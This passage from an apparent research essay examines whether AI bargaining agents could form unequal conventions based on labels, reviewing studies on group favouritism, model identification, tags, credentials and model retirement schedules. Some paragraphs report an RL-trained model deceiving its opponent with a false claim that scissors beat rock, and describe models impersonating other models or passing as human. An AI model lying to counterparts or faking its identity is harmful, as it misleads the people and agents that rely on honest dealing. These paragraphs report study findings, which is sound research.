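The agents mostly did what they had seen their group do. All fifteen OpenAI models showed little favouritism after even splits and favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. Chen concludes that the favouritism is conformity to observed behaviour and finds no evidence of a fixed attachment to one's own group. The models' favouring of the other group is also good evidence against the idea that they are reproducing well-known psychology experiments, which would lead them to favour their own group.

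The last column covers a script in which the group's record conflicts with an individual's. The groups favoured themselves, but the insider on offer had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back towards the insider. Agents in the tag model can judge an opponent only by its tag, but the stronger models went by individual records here, so for them a group convention should matter mainly with strangers and less as individual records build up.

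Like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 split evenly in live play but responded strongly to a polarised script. Astra had opened every live game with an even split, so the behaviour it then observed was also even. When Chen showed Astra only its own past decisions from the biased script, its favouritism was 0.2 points, compared with 5.0 when it saw only other agents' decisions.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split points evenly in live play. It copied its group when the group favoured outsiders, but barely did so when the group favoured itself. If it behaved this way in bargaining, it might more readily adopt a custom of giving way than one of taking more.

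The size of the effects depended on how Chen worded the task. On the smaller and mid-sized GPT-4 models, rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed most or all of the history effect, which fell from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini. In nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above two points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for these nine. Each figure averages eight societies or fewer, and fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company.

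A later experiment supports the conformity explanation in a setting Chen had not used to derive it. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five scripted rounds. Chen then tried different remedies and measured favouritism fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand, which showed what the whole group approved of, worked better than compensation.

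### Favouring a group and yielding to one

These results are limited evidence for the tag model. Agents with arbitrary labels did treat one another differently after a history of doing so, but the recipients in Chen's task had no say, whereas in the Nash demand game either side can cause the bargain to fail.

That difference changes the best reply. In the costly version of Chen's task, an agent earns the most by keeping all ten points, whatever its history. Without a history, the agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. With one, they kept 2.8 or fewer on all but two of the OpenAI models. History moved them further from the best reply, so they were conforming, which can reduce the conforming agent's own earnings.

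Refusal also has different consequences in Chen's task than in a bargaining convention. On thirteen of the fifteen models, agents that their own group had mistreated kept eight or nine of the ten points, so withholding left them with more points. A light agent that refuses to yield in a 70/30 convention loses the 30 it could have had. Yielding under the threat of no deal keeps the unequal convention in place, and Chen's task has no such threat.

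Favouring one's own group also does not by itself make one group better off than the other. If two groups of equal size both give eight points to insiders and two to outsiders, members of both groups receive the same amount on average. In a discriminatory convention, by contrast, one group demands 70 and the other accepts 30. The closest thing to yielding in Chen's results is the reversed script, in which agents gave more to outsiders because their own group had done so. This suggests that agents can learn a custom of deferring to another group, but it does not show that they would do so to avoid losing a deal.

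Agents that copied their own group in the Nash demand game would behave differently from the tag model's agents, which best-reply to the demands they remember. Both rules would preserve an established 70/30 convention. Under copying, it would persist because light agents would see other light agents demanding 30 and dark agents would see other dark agents demanding 70. If the dark agents all switched to 50, best-replying light agents would also ask for 50 once demands of 50 filled more than 3/5 of their memories. Light agents that copied one another would keep asking for 30, leaving 20 unclaimed.

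Copying would also remove the long-run advantage of equal splits, as replying to the most common remembered demand did for Poza and colleagues' agents. An agent that follows the majority of its group changes its demand once about half the group has changed, whether the starting point is an even split or 70/30. But copying gives two groups no reason to settle on compatible demands. If dark agents demanded 70 and light agents 50, every bargain between them would fail, and pure copiers would keep making the same demands. For an unequal convention to form, agents would need to respond at least somewhat to payoffs.

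Agents can copy their group only if they can see what its members do. In a private negotiation, an agent sees its own demand and its counterpart's, but not those of other agents with its label. The agent would need a shared record or common training to learn its group's custom. This matters for a model like Astra, which mostly ignored its own past behaviour and responded to what others had done.

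An experiment on yielding would therefore need a threat of no deal, visible labels and a record of earlier bargains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the threat, in a Nash demand game over 100 tokens where players get nothing if they fail to agree. The game as defined has no groups, so the obvious next step would be to add labels and histories.

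### Reinforcement learning on splitting games

Training can change how readily a model yields. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on games between copies of the same model in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, and two games about splitting items over ten rounds. In one of the splitting games, Trust-and-Split, each player receives a hidden rock, paper or scissors hand every round. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want.

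If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. A player who asks for all ten coins gets five if the opponent also asks for ten, and 6.7 if the opponent asks for five. Within a single round, asking for everything is always the best choice and guarantees at least half the coins.

Standard reinforcement learning, in which each player tries to increase its own reward, led all the model families tested to play greedily. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. Each earned an average of 27.5 per round, but could have earned 50 if they had always given the coins to the player who valued them more.

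This training added up rewards across all ten rounds, so it was not myopic in the tag model's sense. A discount made the last round of Trust-and-Split count for about 69 percent as much as the first. But each player's training treated the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the other was learning too. As a result, the agents learned the same greedy play that a myopic agent would have chosen.

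Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of the other player's interests. A player's advantage in a round, A, measures how much better the game went for it from then on than in other games with the same random draws. B is the other player's advantage. The training gives the move in round t a credit of

A_t + β × γ × B_t × (γ × A_(t−1) + γ² × A_(t−2) + ...),

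where γ is the discount and β sets the strength of the added term. If the game has gone well for the player so far, the sum in brackets is positive, and moves that help the other player earn extra credit. If it has gone badly, they lose credit. With β = 2 and γ = 0.96, a sum of −0.5 and a move that gives the other player an advantage of 1 would lower the credit by 0.96.

The method produced agents that cooperated, punished greedy partners and later returned to cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 when they played one another. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0, whereas agents trained to maximise the joint reward earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings failed.

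Greedy play in these games does not imply that a trained model would always demand High in the Nash demand game. Under the proportional rule, two greedy players each get half the coins, whereas two players who demand High in the Nash game get nothing. A model trained in the Nash game against opponents who demanded 70 would receive 30 for yielding and nothing otherwise, so ordinary reinforcement learning should teach it to yield.

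Agents that share weights can still learn opposite roles and use a signal to choose between them. In most Trust-and-Split runs, the Advantage Alignment agents learned to ask for nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. The hands reflect real differences in value and change from round to round, so the gains even out. If the signal were a permanent tag, the gains would go to the same agents every time.

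Training against fixed opponents produces a more one-sided result. Piche and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with fixed weights that they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, in a different bargaining task, a trained model with 30 billion parameters obtained more than twice the reward and surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

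Reinforcement learning can make AI agents less likely to yield. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models tended to give in once a partner rejected their first proposal. After reinforcement learning, they conceded more selectively and protected the items they valued most. This firmness did not lead to more failed negotiations in one game, where 0.5 percent ended without a deal, compared with 4.5 percent for a version trained by imitation alone. If one developer trains its agents this way and another does not, unequal shares could follow the developers' labels because the agents differ in skill, a difference the tag model does not require.

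Shared training also makes collective refusal possible. A lone light agent gains nothing by demanding half, but a developer could change all light agents at once. Suppose every dark agent remembers 20 Low demands and all light agents start demanding 50. After six failed bargains with light agents, a dark agent's best reply is to demand 50 as well. Each light agent has then given up about 180 and gains 20 in every later bargain, so it recovers the loss after nine more. Collective refusal works only if the dark agents keep learning from each encounter. If their developer trains them to hold out, every bargain fails until one side gives way, and the side with the better fallback can wait longer.

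## Whether labels on AI agents are visible, fixed and arbitrary

Collective refusal works only if the dark agents can see that the agents who refused were light. In the tag model they always can. AI agents, however, may misread each other's labels. Developers can also change the labels, and some labels reveal how able an agent is.

### What gives an agent away

An agent's most obvious label is the name it gives in a greeting, profile or message header. A counterpart can also pick up unintended clues, such as writing style or the way the agent moves around a website, which could reveal the agent's origin even if it gives no name.

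In 2025, language models were poor at identifying which model had written a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to pick the writer from ten models did little better than chance. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models recognised their own family fairly well and others badly. Models named the right family 33.8 percent of the time when the model that wrote the text was old enough to appear in their training data, and 14.9 percent when it was newer, which is no better than guessing among the five families.

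Models that appear to recognize their own output can be relying on a trivial clue. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models had to pick out their own solution from a pair of computer programs. Most picked the longer one, so wordy models appeared to recognize their own work and terse models scored well below chance. Agents could still settle on a convention with one set of terms for wordy counterparts and another for terse ones, as long as the clue was reliable.

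The best models have since improved a great deal. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed frontier models one text at a time, with no tools and no list of candidates, and asked which company's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right company for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 percent of those from the other eight companies. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, possibly because the smaller companies had trained their models on the larger ones' output.

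Frontier models can also tell AI writing from human writing. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. But those texts averaged about 750 words, and a counteroffer may be a single sentence. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and language-model agents talked in short live group chats and then judged who was human. The people did fairly well, but the agents did badly, judging too many of the other participants to be human. That experiment used earlier models than Desai and colleagues did, so it is hard to know how much of the agents' worse performance comes from the shorter messages.

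An agent's behaviour can also reveal the model behind it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews methods of identifying models this way. One distinguished 14 models by the actions and timings that a website records while an agent browses it. Another gives a coding agent specially designed tasks and identifies which of 36 models it uses by how it solves them. A bargaining agent would not normally have such tools, but a marketplace could use one on every visitor and display the result, making the label visible to everybody.

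In most of these experiments, researchers asked the model to identify the writer. A purchasing agent negotiating a price has no such instruction and may never consider who built its counterpart. A declared name is therefore much more likely to affect its demands than one it would have to infer.

### How reliable a tag has to be

*Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd, O'Connor and a colleague, studied what happens to unequal conventions when agents sometimes misread tags. In its simulations, 50 blue agents and 50 red agents divide a resource of 10 by demanding 4, 5 or 6, and the blue agents receive more when bargaining fails. Each agent has one demand for counterparts showing tag A and another for those showing tag B. In every round, each agent bargains with all the others. Agents then pair up within their own group, and the one that earned less copies the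 other's demands with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

When the blue fallback was 3, the red fallback was 0 and the tags identified the groups perfectly, the blue agents took 6 and left the red agents 4 in more than 70 percent of runs. Even splits emerged in about 20 percent. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues then made the tags unreliable, so that members of a group sometimes showed the other group's tag. The table gives the results of 100 runs for each setting in which one group's tags were unreliable and the other's were perfect.

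| Chance that an agent shows the other group's tag | Blue tags unreliable: even split | Blue tags unreliable: blue takes 6 | Red tags unreliable: even split | Red tags unreliable: blue takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 72% | 26% | 72% |
| 25% | 88% | 10% | 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 92% | 3% | 52% | 46% |
| 75% | 96% | 0% | 83% | 6% |
| 100% (both groups show the same tag) | 93% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

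A little noise in the stronger group's tags nearly eliminated the unequal convention, but the same noise in the weaker group's tags left it the most common outcome.

The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose agents split 10 evenly within each group, while between groups blue agents demand 6 and red agents demand 4. If a red agent mistakes a blue agent for a red one, it demands 5 while the blue agent demands 6, and the bargain fails. If a blue agent makes the same mistake, it demands 6 while the other demands 5, and the bargain fails again. When an agent of either color mistakes a red agent for a blue one, the demands are 5 and 4, and both agents get what they asked for.

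This lets us work out when following the convention stops being beneficial. Let q be the chance that a blue agent looks red. A blue agent meets about q blue agents that look red for every red agent it meets.

- If it demands 6 from all of them, it earns 6 − 3q on average from the red agent and 3q from the others, which adds up to 6.
- If it demands 5, it earns 5 from the red agent and q × (5 − 2q) from the others.

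The second total is larger once q exceeds about 22 percent. Let r be the chance that a red agent looks blue. By the same reasoning, a red agent earns 4 + 4r by demanding 4 from everyone who looks blue, and 10r by demanding 5, so it should switch to demanding 5 once r exceeds two-thirds. Both thresholds fit the simulations, in which the convention had almost disappeared at 25 percent with unreliable blue tags and collapsed between 50 and 75 percent with unreliable red tags.

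The thresholds depend on the payoffs. In the 30/50/70 game with no fallback for either side, they are about 18 percent for the group that gets 70 and 43 percent for the group that gets 30.

If agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the stronger group, their tags would be reliable enough to make yielding worthwhile in either game, since the best models misidentify these agents' writing only about 2 percent of the time. The same models misidentify writing by other companies' agents at least 65 percent of the time, often attributing it to one of the three large companies. That error rate is close to the point where yielding stops being worthwhile in the 4/5/6 game and well past it in the 30/50/70 game. An agent that others usually mistake for Claude may get Claude's terms without trying to. But these error rates come from long texts, and they matter only if the agents don't announce their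 names.

### Names that cost nothing to change

An agent can announce any name its operator chooses, and a developer can rename a million agents by editing one line of text. People usually can't change the traits that O'Connor's models were meant to represent, such as skin colour.

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues also let agents change tags. In each round, every agent had a 2 percent chance of being paired with a random agent from either group and adopting its tag. When agents copied the demands of successful members of their own group, they also copied their tags. Even splits became much more common at every level of blue advantage, and raising the chance to 10 percent gave similar results.

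Who could change tags mattered as much as how often. When only red agents could, they adopted the blue tag whenever they faced bad terms, and even splits were likely. When only blue agents could, they usually got the larger share, because they learned to show a tag that distinguished them from the red agents, who could not change theirs.

Camouflage did not always lead to equality. In some runs both groups ended up showing the same tag, yet blue agents demanded 6 from everyone and red agents demanded 4. Agents copy demands only from their own group, so the groups can keep different habits after their tags have merged. Blue agents then make incompatible demands of one another, and the arrangement benefits them only when their fallback is above 2. Something similar could happen with AI agents. Copies of one model share their training, so one developer's agents could all learn to demand more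 than another's without any visible label.

A new name also may not hide an agent's style. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) examines whether models can pass for one another. In its test, a model questions an unknown counterpart, which is equally likely to be another copy of the same model or a different model instructed to imitate it. The imitator passes if the questioner's chance of guessing correctly which one it faces is at most one half plus a small margin. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro persuaded Claude Opus 4.6 that it was Claude, partly by admitting that it was performing.

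The nine models tested ranked broadly the same in these games as on standard benchmarks. If the same is true of agents in a market, the agents with the most to gain from passing as a stronger model would often be the worst at it.

A developer can also help copies of its agent recognise one another. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an agent that asks its counterpart for a password stored in its own configuration. An imitator that has never met a genuine copy fails, but one that can question a genuine copy beforehand may ask it for the password.

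*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes research showing that a provider can also fake identity by training a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint, the pattern of behaviour that investigators use to identify it. Agents may benefit from posing as human too. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), agents favoured their own group when allocating rewards but stopped when the experimenters told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The bias could return when the agents were unsure whether their counterparts were human. An agent that convinced others it was human could escape this bias, and the Turing Hotel results suggest that convincing them might not be difficult.

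### Verified identity and its side effect

Cryptography can prove identity more securely than a password. A trusted registry can issue an agent a credential linked to a secret key, and the agent can then sign its messages to prove that it holds the key without revealing it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* mentions a system that uses cryptographic records to support claims about which service handled a request. It also warns that proving identity at one level does not prove it at the others. For example, a credential could prove which company runs an agent without proving which model version produced a particular message.

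If an agent cheats, leaks data or breaks a contract, verified identity helps the injured party know whom to hold responsible. This matters more the more an agent can do without supervision.

But verification would also create a condition that unequal conventions need, because a verified name is easy to read, hard to fake, and impossible for an agent to drop when it brings bad terms. In the simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, reliable tags that nobody could change most often left the weaker group with 4. This could happen even if nobody intended it. They draw a parallel with laws that once restricted how marginalised racial groups could dress, which helped preserve the hierarchy by making it harder to blur identities.

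A voluntary credential scheme could have the same effect even if only some companies joined. If the large developers obtained credentials first, an agent without one could no longer pass as theirs, so the missing credential would itself become a tag. This resembles the simulation in which only blue agents could change their tags. The results on unreliable tags suggest that partial adoption would be enough, since the convention depended most on the stronger group being easy to recognise.

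Accountability does not require that counterparts see the label. A registry could keep the agent's identity and disclose it only in a dispute, while other agents saw a persistent pseudonym, which could still carry a record of past deals. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues point to anonymous orchestra auditions as a way to reduce the information that identity gives others without asking anyone to change.

Such a scheme would work only if the rest of the exchange did not reveal the company. The frontier models in Desai and colleagues' experiment could probably undo much of the anonymity if agents exchanged long written messages. A marketplace that accepted only numerical offers in a fixed format would leave far fewer clues, though the timing and size of the offers might still help identify the company. It would also prevent the explanations and package deals that make language-model agents useful negotiators.

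### When a label tells agents something useful

The dark and light tags are arbitrary, but an AI model's name can indicate how capable and cautious an agent is and how it tends to negotiate. Treating two models differently may therefore simply reflect predictions about how they will behave.

Models do use names in this way. Choi and colleagues had one model explain mathematics problems to another, sometimes telling the explainer which model it was helping. Weaker models solved up to 10 percent more problems when the explainer was told their names, apparently because it wrote simpler and more structured explanations for them. Stronger models hardly benefited. Here the label helped the model it identified, but a negotiator could use the same information to ask for more.

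There is also direct evidence that how bargaining goes depends on which two models are playing. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. One of its eight games was divide-a-dollar, the Nash demand game with a free choice of demand and a fallback of zero. Each pair played five rounds, and after each round the players saw each other's demand and the reasoning behind it.

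Before the games, the researchers fed the same texts to all the models and compared their internal activity. This gave each pair a similarity score, where 0 means no similarity and 1 means identical representations. Pairs with higher scores earned more. In divide-a-dollar, the estimated gain from going from 0 to 1 was between 13.7 and 29.9 percent, depending on the texts. Actual scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92 on the general-language texts.

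Potter and colleagues found that the similarity score still predicted earnings when they controlled for the gap between the two players' demands. The gap itself did not predict earnings, which suggests that the result doesn't arise simply because similar models ask for similar amounts. The result also held when they controlled for differences in general ability. Across the four cooperative games combined, similarity was a stronger predictor than whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, split text into units the same way or differed in size.

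The study involved no population and no history of dealing between groups, so a convention cannot explain the result. The result means that an accurate label has predictive value. An agent that learns it is facing a very different model has some reason to expect their demands to clash, and might sensibly ask for less. However, the study measured how each player's earnings varied with similarity, not whether one kind of model consistently took the larger share. When two models often demand too much, both lose money, which is inefficient but not discriminatory.

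### Separating convention from prediction

Suppose agents built on model X usually get 30 out of 100 when they bargain with agents built on model Y. X's agents may concede to every opponent. Or they may concede only because Y's agents demand 70, while Y's agents demand 70 because X's agents concede. Both sides predict correctly in either case, so the accuracy of their predictions can't show which explanation is right.

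A better test varies the model and the label separately. An experimenter could take a market in which the split already exists and add four kinds of newcomer: X under its own name, X under Y's name, Y under its own name and Y under X's name. Each newcomer would bargain until its demands settled. If earnings depended only on the name, the split would be a convention. If they depended only on the model, the split would reflect a difference in bargaining skill. If they depended on both, it would be a mixture of the two.

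Swapping all agents' labels at once seems simpler but could mislead. In the tag model, agents sort the demands they remember by the opponent's tag and ignore their own. If all dark and light agents swapped tags in the middle of the published 70/30 run, the former dark agents would meet opponents wearing the dark tag. They would expect these opponents to demand half, as other dark agents had before the swap. The former light agents would likewise expect opponents wearing the light tag to demand half. Both sides would demand 50, and the inequality would vanish immediately. An experimenter who expected the higher share to move with the dark tag would wrongly conclude that the tag had not mattered.

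Given the evidence on detection, the newcomers should also bargain with numbers alone, because a fluent message may reveal that the agent under Y's name is really X. The researcher should look at each market separately. In the model, if the groups start out equal, either label can end up with the larger share, so an average over many markets may show perfect equality even if every market is unequal.

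### What meaningless labels do to language models

Some experiments have kept the model fixed and varied only the label, but none of them tested bargaining. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven peers who all chose the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3 percent of trials. The rate was 16.4 percent when the experimenters assigned the model and its peers to the same colour group, and 4.2 percent when they assigned them to different groups. Swapping the two colours reproduced the results within 1 percent, so the models were responding to whether the label was shared, not to the particular colour.

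Real labels had a weaker effect than these invented ones. The models followed peers from a different model family 6.9 percent of the time and human peers 11.8 percent of the time, the latter not significantly different from the unlabelled case. The green group's label gave a model no reason to doubt its answers, whereas belonging to another model family might have. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced conformity overall and removed most of the label effects, though the colour groups still made a small difference.

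Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, followed labelled agents over a longer period. Each simulation had 20 agents built on the same model, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random target, and the agent chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise it. These actions raised or lowered trust scores by fixed amounts, and the agents saw their own scores before acting. Lee ran 20 random starts, or seeds, for each of six model families under three conditions.

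When the agents could not see one another's labels, they trusted both groups about equally. When they could, agents in all six model families treated their own group better. On a scale from 0 to 1, final average trust was higher for the agent's own group than for the other group, by 0.014 for OLMo at the low end and 0.100 for Qwen3 at the high end. In one example, a Qwen3 agent with the same trust score for two targets complimented the one that shared its label and gave the other a neutral greeting. The gap was still growing after 500 turns. Its size depends on the simulation's rules, under which a friendly act raises trust on both sides, so the agents' choices of action are better evidence than the final scores.

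The labels had an effect even when agents saw few of them. In the main version, each agent read the labels of all 19 other agents. When Lee mentioned only the agent's own label and its current target's, the models still showed between 34 and 80 percent of the effect.

In the third condition, Lee made generosity scarce by letting agents cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. This did not increase the bias, and the average trust gap was smaller than before in all six families. The result is roughly consistent with Chen's finding that a label alone does little when giving is costly, although compliments remained free in Lee's experiment.

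The labels were arbitrary because the same model ran the agents in both groups, so Lee's result cannot be prediction based on ability. But, like the favouritism Chen found, it is not a discriminatory convention. In the Falcon runs with visible labels, Kappa and Tilon agents trusted each other equally, with an average score of 0.624 in each direction. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Lee cautions that the results may not apply to frontier models. Bias of this kind might still give bargaining an uneven start if one group were larger or had a better fallback.

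A label that at first predicts how agents behave can also become the basis of a convention. Suppose that X is timid at first, and its agents ask for 30 so often that Y's agents learn to demand 70. If X's developer later fixes the timidity, each X agent still does best to accept 30. The newcomer test would attribute the unequal split to the model before demands of 70 became customary and to the label afterwards, even though nobody chose the label arbitrarily.

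## Long repeated play and the effect of retraining

If X's agents keep accepting 30 after their developer has fixed their timidity, it matters how long they do so. In the tag model, only random errors can end an unequal convention, and the agents follow the same decision rule throughout the simulation. AI developers replace the decision rule several times a year. A market of AI agents may therefore never run long enough for errors to restore equal shares, but a new model version could restore them much sooner, or end them where they already exist.

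### Waiting times in the model

Axtell and colleagues started ten agents without tags in the fractious state, where some demand High and others Low, and had each agent make a random demand 10 percent of the time. They counted the periods until Middle demands filled at least 90 percent of every agent's memory. This took more than 100,000 periods on average with a memory of 13 demands, and about a million with a memory of 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents.

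Random errors are much less likely to make an agent concede when its memory is longer, although the share of errors needed stays the same. In the published 70/30 run, where agents remember 20 demands, the chance that a given dark agent is conceding at any moment is about 0.15 percent. With a memory of ten, it would concede after three mistaken Middle demands, and the chance would be about 2.5 percent. With a memory of 100, it would concede only after 29, and the chance would be roughly one in a hundred billion.

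Population size matters because a few conceding agents change nothing while the others behave as before. *Positive feedback in coordination games* describes waiting times as a well-known problem that worsens as populations grow. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* finds the same exponential growth in waiting times in a different evolutionary model, where one strategy has to take over a population whose payoffs favour a mixture of strategies.

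Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long class divisions last, because exits were too rare to study, and they left the expected lifetime as an open problem. They expected exits to be easiest in small populations with short memories, but even populations with ten agents of each tag, a memory of ten and an error rate of 10 percent hardly ever left a class division. Fractious populations had reached equity in only about a thousand periods on average. The million periods therefore measure how long it takes to escape disorder, and escaping inequality takes longer by an unknown amount.

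In the table below, a period is one bargain per agent on average. The billion-period figure comes from Axtell and colleagues, who report that a fractious run with 100 agents lasted at least that long.

| Event in the model | Periods | At one bargain a day | At one an hour | At one a minute | At one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class split forms (published run) | 225 | 7 months | 9 days | under 4 hours | under 4 minutes |
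| Disorder gives way to equity (10 agents, memory of 18) | 1 million | 2,700 years | 114 years | 23 months | 12 days |
| A fractious state still holds (100 agents, memory of 10) | over 1 billion | 2.7 million years | 114,000 years | 1,900 years | 32 years |

Axtell and colleagues note that people in human societies cannot have a million interactions each. They borrow the term "broken ergodicity" from physics for a system that could in principle reach every state but stays in one region for longer than anyone will observe it. Over short spans, the chance of leaving that region is roughly the number of periods divided by the average wait. With an average wait of a million periods, ten agents that bargain once an hour have less than a 1 percent chance of leaving within a year. If they bargain once a minute, the chance is about 40 percent.

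### Faster agents and larger markets

Software agents could bargain every minute, which would shorten the wait for equal shares by a fixed factor, but each added agent multiplies the wait. Moving from one bargain a day to one a minute makes it 1,440 times shorter. Going from ten agents to 100, with the same memory of ten, lengthened the wait in the fractious state from about a thousand periods to more than a billion, even though the larger population had a higher error rate, which should have helped it escape. In a market with thousands of agents, size would lengthen the wait far more than speed would shorten it.

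This conclusion depends on random matching. Axtell and colleagues note that neighbourhoods can greatly reduce the effect of population size, since a small cluster of agents can switch without waiting for the rest. AI agents that deal with a few regular partners could therefore change their terms quickly, even in a large market.

A thousand copies that share one memory learn as a single agent, so a large market may contain only a few learners. But the record they share is also very long, so the copies' independent errors average out in it. The chance of one in a hundred billion applies to a memory of 100 demands, and a busy developer's record could hold millions.

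The wait also depends on how often agents depart from their best reply, and operators are losing one way to control that. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature adjusts how random the choice is, though random wording does not necessarily produce random demands. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists this setting as removed from the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface, and Anthropic tells developers to guide the model through its prompt instead. In Weisbuch's simulations without tags, making agents less decisive for a while could permanently undo an unequal state. An operator of Claude agents would now have to attempt this with instructions.

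### How often developers replace their models

Commercial models stay in service for about a year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, 12 months after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, after 14 months. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a retired model fail. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, 16 months after its release. Google can give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on its developer forum.

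Products built on these models switch sooner. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in February 2026, about six months after their release. GitHub later scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal in September, about seven months after its release. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from its coding agent, Codex, less than six months after the model's release, for users who sign in with ChatGPT.

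New versions come out even faster. Anthropic promises to keep each model for at least a year, and the dates it gives imply that it released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about one every two months. *OpenAI API models*, a page on the third-party tracker endoflife.date, dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol to 17 November, seven weeks later.

Agents that bargain hourly could form a class split like the published one well before their model version is replaced. Agents that bargain daily would need more than seven months, and Copilot would have changed the model by then. So a convention often has time to form under a single version, but random errors rarely have time to undo it.

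A new version reaches agents at different times because customers can move early or wait for the deadline. GitHub let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 after it dropped the model for others. Unlike in the tag model, a customer that switches can change all of its agents together, and the same change eventually reaches every customer.

### How much a new version changes

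In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the Nash demand game, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent of the resource, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played one another, their average demands mostly fell between 32 and 51 percent.

Affonso traces how cooperation, but not demands, changed from one version to the next. He used ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a common pool. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

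| Model line | Oldest | Next | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1, 53.7% | GPT-5.3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5, 28.5% | Gemini 3, 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3, 56.2% | Gemini 3.1, 35.7% | |

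Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's. Part of OpenAI's fall may reflect size, because the comparison is between a Mini and a smaller Nano, but the rate fell by a factor of eight even within the Mini line. The larger models did not follow the same trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, although these figures come from a single trial per condition.

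However, Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less than others, and he treats cooperation and bargaining as separate traits. His results are therefore direct evidence that a new version can change how a model treats its counterparts, but only indirect evidence that it changes what the model demands. He also gave the models no standing instructions, which deployed agents usually have.

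### How training sets the opening demand

In the tag model, an agent that has never met the other group makes its first demand at random, but a language model's first demand depends on its training and instructions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers some evidence of how training shifts that demand. The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after training on human preferences, and tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games such as bargaining and negotiation.

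The base models predicted people's choices better than the preference-trained models in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The preference-trained models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that preference training shifts models towards what people approve of and away from what people do. They did not test how the models themselves play, but an agent that expects its counterpart to be fair has a reason to open by demanding half.

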